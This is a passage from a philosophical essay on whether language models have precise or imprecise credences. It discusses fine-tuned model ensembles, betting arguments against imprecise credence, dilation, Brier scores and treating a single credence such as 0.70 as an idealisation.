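A range of credences across fine-tuned versions is harder to attribute to one model. Five versions can disagree, with precise credences between 0.62 and 0.78, without any of them having an imprecise credence. Manchingal and colleagues describe their adapters as a test of how far the answers depend on training choices that the data don't settle. That dependence primarily reflects a developer's uncertainty about how to train the model. The researchers also prove that an extra adapter can widen the range but never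 narrow it. If the range were what each version believed, training a sixth version could change what the other five believed, which would be strange.

Some of the spread had nothing to do with belief. On one set of trivia questions, the versions disagreed about the first token because one of them began its answers with a lower-case letter. Agreement between the versions can also be misleading, since they share one pretrained network and may share its errors. But if a developer runs the five versions as a single system that answers only when the commitment rule allows it, that system acts as if its credences were imprecise, and an interpretationist can attribute the range to it.

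### What ranges cost

An interpreter who can't justify 0.70 over 0.71 might assign a range instead, such as 0.62 to 0.78. But she then has to justify 0.62 over 0.63 and 0.78 over 0.79. If she says that the endpoints are vague, she has to explain how a vague range guides choices.

Even a range with exact endpoints leaves many choices unsettled. One common rule permits any option that is best according to at least one function in the set. Suppose someone offers the model a ticket on Fincher for 70 cents and, later, a ticket against him for 25 cents. The rule permits refusing the first ticket, which is worth only 62 cents if Fincher's probability is 0.62, and refusing the second, which is worth only 22 cents if his probability is 0.78. By refusing both, the model misses the chance to buy a guaranteed dollar for 95 cents. Someone who maximised expected winnings with a precise credence would never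 refuse both, because they would buy the first ticket if their credence in Fincher were above 0.70 and the second if it were 0.70 or lower. Elga argues from cases like this that credences should be precise.

Some philosophers reply that whether a choice is rational depends on one's earlier choices, a claim Carr calls controversial. This reply helps even less when a language model receives the two offers in separate conversations, because neither conversation contains a record of the other choice.

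Under another rule, the model chooses the option with the best worst case. This rule has trouble with dilation, in which learning something turns a precise credence into a range. Suppose the model's credence that Fincher has visited Belgrade runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and its credence that a fair coin has landed heads is 0.5. A reliable friend offers to tell it whether the two claims match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If she says they match, each probability function in the model's set now gives heads the probability it gave Belgrade, and if she says they don't, it gives heads 1 minus that probability. Either way, the model's credence in heads now runs from 0.2 to 0.8.

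Suppose the model can also buy a ticket on heads for 45 cents. Before the friend speaks, every function gives an expected profit of 5 cents. Afterwards, whatever she says, the worst case is an expected loss of 25 cents, so the model refuses the ticket. If it foresees this, it has a reason to turn down free information.

A further problem is that ordinary evidence will never narrow a model's credence in a hypothesis if it ranges from 0 to 1. Favourable evidence raises the probability that nearly every function in the set assigns to the hypothesis, but some functions started so low that the range still begins at 0. Lyon responds that someone with no evidence should have no credence, so there is no range to narrow. An interpreter could say the same about propositions on which a model has no information.

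### One number as an idealisation

People who use language models often need a single number. If Fincher did direct the film, a forecast of 0.70 has a Brier score of 0.09, but a range of 0.62 to 0.78 has scores from 0.05 to 0.14, which makes the range hard to compare with another model's forecast. A developer also has to decide whether the model answers or abstains, and she can't decide from a range that straddles her threshold. Lyon quotes Patrick Maher's view that a single number is simpler than a set and likely to be more fruitful.

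One number can also predict behaviour well. Suppose ticket prices are spread evenly from 0 to 100 cents, and the price at which the model stops buying varies evenly between 62 and 78. The rule "it buys below 70 cents" then predicts about 96% of its decisions. Predictive accuracy matters more to interpretationists than to most philosophers, because it helps determine which interpretation is best.

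But, as with Dennett's patterns, a neighbouring rule works almost as well. Over 1,000 bets, using the rule "it buys below 69 cents" instead would add less than one mistake on average. The usefulness of 0.70 therefore supports the claim that the model's credence is around 0.70, but not that it is exactly 0.70, which would rule out 0.69. Similarly, in Lyon's example, the peak of Mount Kosciuszko has no exact location, but we can still reasonably give its coordinates to six decimal places.

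Treating 0.70 as an idealisation is harmless when the other credences that fit the model's behaviour would lead to the same result. If a developer wants the model to answer whenever its credence is above 0.5, she can write 0.70 and ignore the rest of the range. If her threshold is 0.75, the model should abstain at 0.70 and answer at 0.78. Its behaviour fits both credences, but she would not know that if she saw only 0.70.
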